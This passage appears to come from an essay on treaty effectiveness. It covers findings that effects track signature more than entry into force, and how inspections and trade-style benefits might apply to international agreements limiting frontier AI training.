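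Another of their findings complicates the case for enforcement. Effects were largest in studies that measured from a treaty's signature, much smaller in those that measured from ratification, and absent in those that measured from entry into force. Penalties cannot apply until a treaty is in force, so if the pattern is real, something earlier must cause much of the effect. Poirier suggests that the cause is the negotiation itself, when officials meet and the press pays attention. An enforcement clause may partly be a sign that governments were serious when they negotiated.

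The finding that oversight did not help should not discourage negotiators from including inspections. It combines results from many kinds of treaty, and a committee that reads governments' reports on their prisons has little in common with inspectors who count chips. Penalties for forbidden training runs would also be useless if nobody could detect the runs. The success of trade treaties is probably more relevant to AI, because their members receive benefits every year that they would lose by cheating. Most draft agreements to limit frontier models specify what states must give up in far more detail than what they would get.
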